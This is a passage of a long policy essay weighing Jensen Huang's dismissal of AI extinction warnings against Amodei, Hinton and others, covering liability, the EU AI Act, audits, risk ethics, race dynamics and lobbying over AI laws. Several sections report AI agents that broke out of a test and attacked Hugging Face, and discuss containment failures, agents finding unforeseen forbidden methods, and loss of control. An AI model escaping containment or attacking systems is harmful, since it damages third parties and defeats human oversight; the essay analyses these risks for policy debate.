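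The safety rules for planes and drugs grew out of real disasters, so Huang could say that they regulate actual harm. They still concern hypothetical harm, since the plane or pill being inspected hasn't hurt anybody yet, but earlier planes have crashed and earlier pills have poisoned people. Since July, there has also been a precedent for harm from AI agents that break out of a test. Rules about containing them would therefore meet Huang's standard, even if rules about extinction don't.

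### What advance rules for AI require

Huang would also act before a disaster in some cases. He told Klein that if companies can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great. His reasons included civil and criminal liability, but shutting a lab before it does damage is a rule made in advance, and a much more drastic one than anything Amodei proposes. Someone would also have to check whether the experiments are contained. Huang's argument that market forces punish unsafe releases doesn't help much with this, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when OpenAI had not released anything.

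The European Union has the most developed advance rules for frontier AI. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model must document how it works, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes a systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

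A developer has to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold but does not need a licence or prior approval to sell it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to withdraw a model.

Such a fine partly solves the problem of the company that can't pay. A company with $20 billion of revenue could lose $600 million for skipping its tests. If it has an even chance of being caught, the expected cost is $300 million, whether or not the model ever hurts anyone. In the worked example, the company's expected loss from a $10 trillion disaster was at most $1 billion, so the fine is a significant addition. It is still far less than the $100 billion of expected harm, so the power to withdraw a model probably matters more.

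The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, the stage when the July attack happened. Developers who sign the code agree to assess risks throughout development, but signing is voluntary.

Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Audits directly address Huang's best argument by giving outsiders some of the knowledge that only the company had. They also avoid the weakness in the FAA's treatment of Boeing, provided the auditors really are independent of the company that pays them. But annual audits may be too infrequent. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months, it quadruples between audits. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be there all year, but so far they depend on companies volunteering to let them in.

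These duties and their costs are modest compared with those of drug approval. They would pass the break-even test described earlier even if catastrophe is unlikely, provided they reduce the risk at all. Nobody has yet shown that they do. The weakness of liability is a reason to want some advance rule, but it doesn't prove that any particular rule works.

Europe has also strengthened liability. A revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it.

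### Who wants relief from the law

Huang told Klein he thinks the companies want to escape antitrust and product liability laws. "When you're asking for regulation, don't ask for relief of the current ones", he said. CNA notes that Nvidia had just bought Hugging Face for $13 billion, so it now owns a company that other developers' agents might damage.

He is right about antitrust. In an essay, Amodei asks the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. The legal danger is real, since Tom's Hardware reports that the companies backing a slowdown already face an antitrust lawsuit that calls their plans "self-serving". But a company with such a waiver would still have to pay anyone it harmed. The waiver should be kept narrow because prices could rise if the companies used it to agree on more than safety.

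Bessent blurred this distinction. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he told the committee that the labs were offering to slow down in return for "a waiver on liability". He named no company, and the waiver in Amodei's plan is different. A week later he repeated the point, telling the industry "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

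Some proposals would limit liability, but they aren't part of the pacing plan. OpenAI backed one of them, the Illinois bill on mass deaths and billion-dollar damage (not SB 315), about five months before Altman endorsed pacing. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish technical details about those products. An early version of California's SB 813, promoted by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, would have given developers a defence in court if a state-approved private body had certified their models.

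There is a respectable case for governments to set safety standards in advance and reduce or remove liability for companies that meet them. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the company, fear of lawsuits can discourage worthwhile work. AI companies could plausibly claim to be in that position, since most of the value of a new medicine discovered with AI would go to patients.

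The bargain depends on the standard, and the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed set a weak one, because developers would have written the required safety reports themselves. The bill would also have removed liability in cases where it still deters accidents. A company worth $100 billion could pay for a $5 billion accident in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a strong reason to prevent one. Under the bill, the company would have owed nothing in court if ordinary carelessness had caused an accident of that size.

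## The charge of arrogance, made by both sides

When a company can do far more harm than it could pay for, other people carry most of the risk. Coxon called the race to build superintelligence a "hubristic gamble" for roughly this reason. Huang says executives who make frightening forecasts have a "God complex", a remark he first made about jobs. Both accuse others of arrogance, but the word covers several faults, and a person can have one without the others.

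### Claiming to know the future

In the April interview, Huang was kinder about the motives of people who warn of an AI apocalypse than he later became. Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* that he said they are trying to be helpful and that it is important to argue for guard rails. He complained that chief executives come to think they know everything, when they should stick to facts.

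Hinton replied in October in a Guardian interview, which DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reports in Chinese. He said he isn't predicting anything and gives a number to convey that the danger is serious. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. This is a good reply, because someone who says 10% is admitting that he doesn't know what will happen. But the period his figure covers has varied, from ten years on the BBC to a few decades in this interview, and a warning whose deadline changes is hard to prove wrong.

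Amodei is more open to the charge of arrogance. In January he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He was more careful about dates, writing in a passage Lockwood quotes from the same essay that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its successors by itself. The unhedged claim of inevitability matters more, because the usual defence of companies like Anthropic depends on it.

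Huang evidently doesn't object to forecasting as such, since he makes confident forecasts too. According to 董 in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he told Klein that the world's need for computing might grow a billionfold, and that supply would not overtake demand next year or in the two or three years after that.

### Believing in the power of one's own product

A second kind of arrogance is thinking that one's own invention could end the world. Coxon wrote of systems that can "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". Amodei's January essay describes "almost unimaginable power", and Quartz counted twelve uses of his phrase for it, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz wrote that the essay read partly as a positioning statement by the head of a leading AI company.

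Huang is in no position to complain about this, because he shares Amodei's belief in the technology's power and rejects only the conclusion about danger. In *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the Klein interview, he compares AI to electricity and the internet and says that people will soon be able to know everything and get anything done. A technology that helps people do anything seems bound to help some of them do terrible things, though Huang could answer that this danger comes from people rather than from runaway machines.

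### Claiming to be the only safe builder

Huang made the third accusation in June 2025, at a press briefing during the VivaTech trade show in Paris. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang added that Amodei thought AI was too expensive for anybody else, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs, "which explains why they should be the only company building it". Huang preferred development in the open, saying "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe".

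An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard for all developers, including Anthropic. On the Big Technology podcast on 30 July, Amodei called the accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). He described his strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company publishes its safety policies and research so that others feel pressure to match them. Nvidia replied that lobbying against open-source AI was "not a 'race to the top'" and would make AI less safe.

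Amodei has the better case on the literal claim. Nobody has produced a statement in which he says what Huang attributed to him, and a man who wanted a monopoly on safe AI would be unlikely to share his safety methods with competitors. But Huang's charge has some basis. In the same podcast, Amodei said he left OpenAI because safety work fails unless a company's leaders are trustworthy and sincere, which implies that some rivals' leaders were not. A year later, Coxon said the prevailing belief inside Anthropic was that nobody else would act responsibly. Believing that nobody else will build AI safely is different from believing that nobody else can, but both beliefs lead to much the same decision about whether to build it.

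Amodei also makes the kind of accusation he resents. He said on the podcast that some "doomers" who argue that AI can't be built safely were talking "nonsense" and were "intellectually and morally unserious", though they could fairly ask how he knows they are wrong.

### Overconfidence about safety

In the Guardian interview, Hinton returned the charge of arrogance, saying that Andreessen, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel regard themselves as supermen and think that people like them should run society. Musk is an awkward fit for this group, since he has been warning about AI for years. Hinton also told CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Hinton has admitted that this objection also applies to his own 10% estimate.

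Huang's confidence that safety is an engineering problem is a more interesting target for the charge of arrogance. He told Klein that the attack on Hugging Face had exposed two such problems. One was containment, since the testers should have isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, which he described as telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that his remedy is verification, meaning checks that a design works as intended. Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into the design itself. Huang thinks most AI companies put 80% into making models more capable, and he expects the proportions to reverse.

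This is sensible advice, and Hubinger would probably welcome the extra staff. But engineers verify a chip by comparing it with a specification. They know what a multiplication circuit should output, so they can recognise an error. Even then they miss some. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor made occasional mistakes in division, and the company set aside $475 million, largely to replace the chips. Nobody has a full specification of good behaviour for an AI agent. A list of forbidden methods covers only those its writers thought of, and a more capable agent will find more that they missed.

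According to 冷眸, Klein also pressed Huang on what happens if the companies themselves can't tell whether a system is safe, and on whether self-improving AI is beyond ordinary software engineering. Huang answered that a company without control should not release the product. That rule is right for a company that knows it has lost control, but it doesn't help one that wrongly believes it is still in control.

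Calling safety an engineering problem also settles less than Huang suggests. Bridges and aircraft are engineering problems, and governments inspect both.

### Whether humility favours either side

Philosophers have spent two decades debating how to respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, disagrees with you. In David Christensen's standard example, from 2007, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less confident, because either could have made the mistake, and the fact that an answer is your own is no reason to think the other person is wrong.

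Adam Elga gave an argument for this the same year. If you thought you were 70% likely to be right whenever you disagreed with a peer, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times, and you would conclude that you were the better judge. It is absurd to reach that conclusion just by disagreeing, without anyone having checked who was right, so Elga argues that you should give your peer's view the same weight as your own.

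Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award for related work, so if any two experts look like peers, they do. Suppose one such expert puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. A simple average gives about 5%, and averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, another common method, gives about 1%. Under either method the worried expert has to lower their estimate substantially, but the sceptic loses the practical argument, because even a 1% chance of killing everyone is enormous. Under the second method, a single estimate of exactly 0% makes the combined figure zero, whatever the other estimates are.

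Thomas Kelly objects to equal weight because one of the two people may have judged the evidence correctly, and the rule would require that person to give up a well-supported belief just because the other made a mistake. Elga himself limits the rule. He points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so many connected matters that neither counts the other as a peer on the subject. Experts on AI are in the same position, since they also disagree about whether machines understand anything, whether they will develop goals and how fast they will improve. Each side can therefore keep its view in good conscience, which is presumably why months of paid argument in the 2022 tournament persuaded so few people.

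I don't think a simple rule for averaging estimates can resolve this. If nobody can forecast AI, humility supports neither 10% nor 0%, and a government should ask which mistake it could more easily correct.

A company that slows down unnecessarily can speed up again, with some loss, but Hinton points out that people get no second chance if AI takes over. This favours audits and short slowdowns over permanent bans. People who are sure that a slowdown would work should also have the humility to doubt it.

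### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

Coxon's accusation that the companies are "gambling with our lives" would hold even if nothing ever went wrong. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver with ten chambers, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man wronged him anyway. By Hubinger's estimate, everyone on Earth faces odds at least as bad as the stranger's.

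A principle that condemns the revolver must still permit ordinary life. Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that if it were wrong to impose any chance of harm on others, hardly anyone could act at all, since every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving meets this condition because nearly everyone gains from having roads, whereas the sleeping stranger gains nothing from the revolver.

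AI falls somewhere between the two. A patient with an incurable disease might gladly accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for faster medical research, while a healthy child has far more to lose. Fairness also depends on who gets the gains, and so far the companies' shareholders have gained much more than most of the people exposed to the risk.

Asking everybody's permission is impossible, because a single refusal would block every airport and power station. Governments decide on people's behalf instead. Coxon says, in Yeniçağ's Turkish version of his thread, that nobody should launch such a gamble from a private company's Slack, the chat software its staff use. One could reply that American voters have a government that knows about the warnings and has chosen not to stop the companies. Business Standard reports that Trump, asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, said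 "No, I don't have any". But about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and had no vote in choosing that government.

Patients who would die during a slowdown haven't agreed to that either. The usual answer is that inflicting harm is worse than failing to help. This works for a company that delays its own product. It is weaker for a government that forbids others to develop a treatment, because the government is blocking help.

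The objection about consent is most damaging to people who agree with Coxon but keep building, because they impose a risk they consider large. Huang, who supplies the chips, imposes almost no risk by his own estimate. But a sincere belief that the risk is small is not a complete excuse. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs an expensive overhaul, talks himself out of his doubts, lets it sail, and collects the insurance when the passengers drown. Clifford held him responsible because he had no right to believe the ship was safe, and said he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely. Whether Huang resembles the shipowner depends on how willing he is to have the risks of AI investigated.

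### Warning about AI and building it

The best defence of a company that does both depends on four claims: somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever this company does; whoever builds it first will strongly affect how things turn out; this company is more careful than its rivals; and its joining the race doesn't speed up the others enough to cancel the benefit. If all four are true, staying out would leave the world in greater danger.

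A made-up example shows how much depends on the last two steps. Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival a 16% risk. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 16%. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 13%. But if the added competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by more than three percentage points, joining makes things worse. If the careful company has underestimated its own risk, and the true figure is 14%, an increase of more than one point is enough to make joining worse.

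Companies are likely to overrate their own caution. When Ola Svenson asked American students in 1981 how safely they drove, 88% placed themselves in the safer half of the group. Every AI company can likewise believe that it is the careful one, and several have said so. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that AI development probably couldn't be stopped and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and they co-founded OpenAI that year. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI in July. The founders all had reasons to distrust the existing companies, but their new companies added to the competition.

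Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this sort of race in "Racing to the precipice", in which teams can skimp on safety to go faster. In their model, the danger rose with the number of teams and with how much teams knew about each other's capabilities. The second finding is a reason for outside evaluators to check a company's safety without telling its rivals who is ahead.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem, the unilateralist's curse. Suppose building a system would be a mistake, and each of five companies independently has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The most optimistic company decides for everybody, even if all five are sincere and fairly competent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each company give more weight to the others'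 judgement before acting alone.

Coxon disputes the first step of the defence. He wrote that anyone who joins the race needs extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, and he thinks one may exist. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he was optimistic about pacing agreements between American companies but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Companies that keep building because they consider the race inevitable help to make it inevitable.

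The defence is therefore respectable only if a company that builds because others would do it worse also wants an agreement that stops or slows everyone, and signs one when it can. As written, Amodei's plan meets that condition. So does a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, which Klein raised with Huang. The signatories write that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Dina reports that Huang rejected this, saying that nobody is pushing the companies to ship untested products. He is right that pressure isn't compulsion, and that a company remains responsible for what it does under pressure. But he offers no reason to expect that companies will resist the pressure.

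### Telling prudence from arrogance

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. Nearly all of his colleagues had begun with the same fear, but they stayed. Rotblat had a condition for changing his mind and acted on it when it was met, although leaving did some harm to his career.

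Executives who warn about AI while building it could state such conditions in public. Anthropic once did, when it pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it later withdrew the pledge. It has been better about outside checks, and deserves credit for letting METR assess how fast its research was moving. In October 2026 METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, according to the show notes for Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*. That speedup is hard to reconcile with pacing, and Kokotajlo publicly asked the company, "Do you want to pace or not?"

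Huang could also say what would change his mind. He has said that a laboratory should be shut if it can't contain its experiments, but not what would raise his own estimate above zero. For example, if independent tests of Nvidia's platform for confining agents showed that more capable agents escaped more often, he would have a reason to think that engineering was falling behind.

He is closer to Amodei on outside checks than his tone suggests, since he told Klein that he supports third-party safety auditors. But he opposes new laws, so a company could presumably refuse or ignore the auditors. According to 董, he also promised that Nvidia would never supply computing power to systems that leave humans out of their evaluation. Keeping that promise might cost Nvidia money, because it would have to find out how its customers test their models and turn some of their orders away.

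## How executives' statements reach policy

Huang's promise to withhold computing power from some systems binds only Nvidia, but his opinions affect everyone else when governments act on them. By September 2026, the president of the United States held very similar opinions, though he didn't necessarily get them from Huang.

### Three routes and a coincidence

An executive can influence a decision by telling a president or minister in private what he thinks, or by supplying a phrase or argument that officials use to justify what they do. His industry can also spend money on lobbyists and election campaigns, which helps politicians who agree with it and frightens some who don't. But the officials may have already made up their minds, in which case the executive only lent them support.

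Dates can help show whether executives influence officials through access, language or money. If access made the difference, the official's position should change soon after a meeting, in the direction the executive wanted. If the official already held that position a year before the meeting, the meeting explains very little. If language made the difference, the executive should have used the phrase first, and it should be more distinctive than general support for innovation, which is common in politics. The effect of money is harder to detect because donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so researchers would have to compare politicians who received money with similar ones who didn't.

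In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part when the group described the attendees as donors rather than just constituents. The experiment didn't measure whether any official changed his mind. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that most lobbying provides free information and labour to politicians who already agree, rather than persuading anyone. If so, an executive can still influence policy just by helping his allies get more done.

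The best evidence that access has worked for Huang concerns exports rather than catastrophic risk. His campaign against the block on Nvidia's H20 chip succeeded in July 2025. That December, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Both changes followed contact with Huang, but the US was also negotiating with China over trade in those months, so the talks may partly explain them.

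Trump has influence over Huang too, because his administration controls which chips Nvidia can sell to China. In April 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip there. In July, after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant licences for those sales. Huang therefore has a commercial reason to avoid contradicting the president.

### The Carolina Principles

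On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at the same meeting where Huang told them not to regulate theoretical harm. Under the principles, governments should apply "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches" where appropriate and make new rules only for matters those approaches can't address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026, in Greek) reports that all twenty members, including China and Russia, agreed to the principles, which also discourage creating new regulators. The ministers left formal adoption to the G20 leaders.

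The dates make it unlikely that Huang was responsible for this. The day before he spoke, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, urged the ministers to avoid writing entirely new rules for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). The same day, a reporter asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whether the administration would take a heavier hand with AI. "No, the opposite", he replied (Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex*). Lutnick also said that getting all twenty countries to agree had taken "an enormous amount of work" (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)), which suggests that the drafting began well before Huang's breakfast session.

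Huang had made a similar argument to Axios in July, but the administration's position predates that too. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

The principles also differ somewhat from Huang's argument. He distinguishes actual harms from theoretical ones, while the principles distinguish problems that existing rules cover from problems they don't. A government that feared losing control of AI could cite the principles in favour of a new law, because the agencies that regulate cars and medicines have no rules on loss of control.

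Executives who asked the G20 for more oversight seem to have had less success. Demis Hassabis urged the officials to set up safety tests, and both he and Altman raised the need for international standards. *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) lists research, commercialisation and "trusted" adoption in its summary of the principles, but no tests. Lutnick did give the other side a hearing, since he had invited both Huang and an Anthropic co-founder to speak.

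### Trump's "hoax" posts

On 14 September Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) prints the posts. Later that day he phoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

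The call can't have given Trump the idea, since he had already posted it. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that a day earlier, in Ireland, he had called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. Huang had said "nonsense" and "science fiction", not "hoax", which Trump has for years called the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments.

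The talk of a conspiracy more probably came from David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI and co-hosts the podcast behind the All-In Summit. Sacks had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and in the week before Trump's posts he and his co-hosts suggested it was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections, as Basu reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

Sacks may even have influenced Huang. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", nine months before Huang made a similar charge to Axios. But Huang had already accused Amodei in June 2025 of wanting to be the only one building AI, and Andreessen had made the regulatory capture argument in 2023. So many people were saying similar things that nobody can establish who persuaded whom.

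Trump also made one argument before Huang did. In his posts, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". About six days later, Huang told CBS that it made no sense to him for people building the technology to stir up fear about it. The argument is obvious enough that Huang could have thought of it without Trump.

Access to a president doesn't guarantee influence over policy. ABC News, citing an anonymous source, reported that Altman met Trump in Dallas the week before the posts. If Altman argued for pacing at that meeting, he didn't persuade Trump.

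Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, sided with Trump. He also suggested that the president and the AI executives should "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out", according to Salon. Policy would then depend on personal access to the president, and everyone who doesn't run an AI company would be left out. But Johnson doesn't simply follow Huang. In November he supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and Nvidia had strong reason to oppose those limits.

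Huang's support probably still helped the president. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all just called for AI to slow down, and the president looked less isolated in calling that a hoax when the head of Nvidia agreed with him on speakerphone.

The administration has sometimes treated the danger as real. In June it placed temporary controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, a step Lutnick regards as a one-off. In September Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and stopping something because it is potentially bad is precaution.

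### The White House accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after those posts, Trump signed a voluntary AI accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Its main measures include internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it leaves open the possibility of later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

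The accord shows one limit of dismissal, because auditors would be unnecessary if AI risk were a hoax. Trump had said that a good president was the only control AI needed, but two weeks later he signed the accord, which includes other controls. Huang also signed, though he conceded little by doing so, since he already supported outside auditors and the accord creates no new law.

A critic could equally say the dismissals succeeded, because the accord reassured the public without changing the law. Voluntary promises don't always prevent new rules, though. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments on safety testing to the Biden White House, and three months later Biden issued an order that made some reporting compulsory. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

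Amodei may have influenced Trump. The external auditors look like a weaker version of the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed on 12 September, and the White House was reportedly planning a meeting with AI executives in the days after Trump's posts. That would fit influence through both access and language, this time in favour of a warning. But the midterm elections were five weeks away and AI had become a political liability for Republicans, so Trump had a reason to sign something even without Amodei's essay.

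Britain provides better evidence that executives' warnings can influence a government. In March 2023 the government published a "pro-innovation" plan for light regulation of AI, which mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and the official statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park that November, when he also launched a government institute to test frontier models.

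The government's emphasis shifted soon after the meeting toward what the executives had been saying in public. But the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google had already been in the news that spring, and a month before the meeting the government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. The executives probably strengthened an interest that Sunak already had.

### The veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

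Industry's best-known victory over an AI safety bill was the defeat of California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of the state, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Meta and Andreessen's firm argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, so the governor, Gavin Newsom, heard from prominent people on both sides.

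On 17 September Newsom spoke at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He asked which risks of AI were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", and worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on open-source developers. Twelve days later he vetoed it. Huang drew almost the same distinction for the G20 two years later, but the nearest source for Newsom's words is another politician, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley. She had contrasted hypothetical with demonstrable risks in a letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, the August before Newsom's speech.

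Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered models according to their cost and size, so it would regulate large models doing trivial things but miss small ones used for something dangerous. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security". But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He also rejected both the view that there was no problem to solve and the view that California had no role in solving it, which put him at odds with those who dismissed the warnings and with OpenAI's argument for leaving the matter to Washington.

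Newsom's stated reason for the veto may not have been his real one, so the lobbying may still have decided the outcome. If it did, it led to a delay and a weaker law, SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto.

Other states also went ahead with legislation. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, after its governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and Illinois requires outside audits. California has also passed SB 813, which began as the certification plan that Fathom promoted, and AB 1405, which began as a register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. Huang, Zuckerberg and Amodei all say they support some kind of outside check, so a bill about auditors is weaker evidence that legislators defied the industry than would be a bill restricting what companies can build.

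### Attempts to override state laws

Much of the industry would like Congress to override, or preempt, such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times* in June, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. His opposition explains little of that result, because state attorneys general and Republican governors had also objected, and several senators were mainly worried about children's safety. A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

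On 3 December 2025, Huang met Trump and complained to reporters about state-by-state regulation. Eight days later Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding. But a draft of the order had leaked two weeks before the meeting, and Trump had called for a single federal standard in July, so the timing alone does not show that Huang influenced the order.

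An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the argument returned to Congress. A draft bill of June 2026 would have overridden state rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November one of the act's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline in which federal rules would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force.

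No bill text had followed by late November, and in early December AP reported that lawmakers had not agreed on whether to override the states. Supporters had the president's backing but had not got preemption through Congress after a year and a half of trying.

### Campaign money

Supporters of preemption also tried to elect a friendlier Congress. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among Leading the Future's biggest donors, and reports that Public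 First has significant backing from Anthropic. Brockman was therefore funding support for light regulation while Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was endorsing pacing.

The table takes its totals and win counts from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and its New York primary figures from Stan. Other trackers give lower totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
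|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th District primary | over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | about $15 million for Bores |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent mostly on safe seats. It lost all three of the competitive general elections it entered, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). If each of its other 45 candidates had a 90% chance of winning without its money, about 40 would be expected to win anyway, which is almost exactly how many did.

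Its largest loss was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

Even in defeating Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, the money helped to elect another supporter of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The spending may still have deterred legislators elsewhere from writing similar bills, though nobody can count how many bills were never written. But it also mobilised its opponents. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

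Public First's results are hard to interpret for a different reason. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, and the Democrats Public First backed won, while its Republicans mostly lost. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attack candidates friendly to the industry. All of their general-election targets lost, but nearly all of those were Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. The wave doesn't explain his defeat, but it was only one race.

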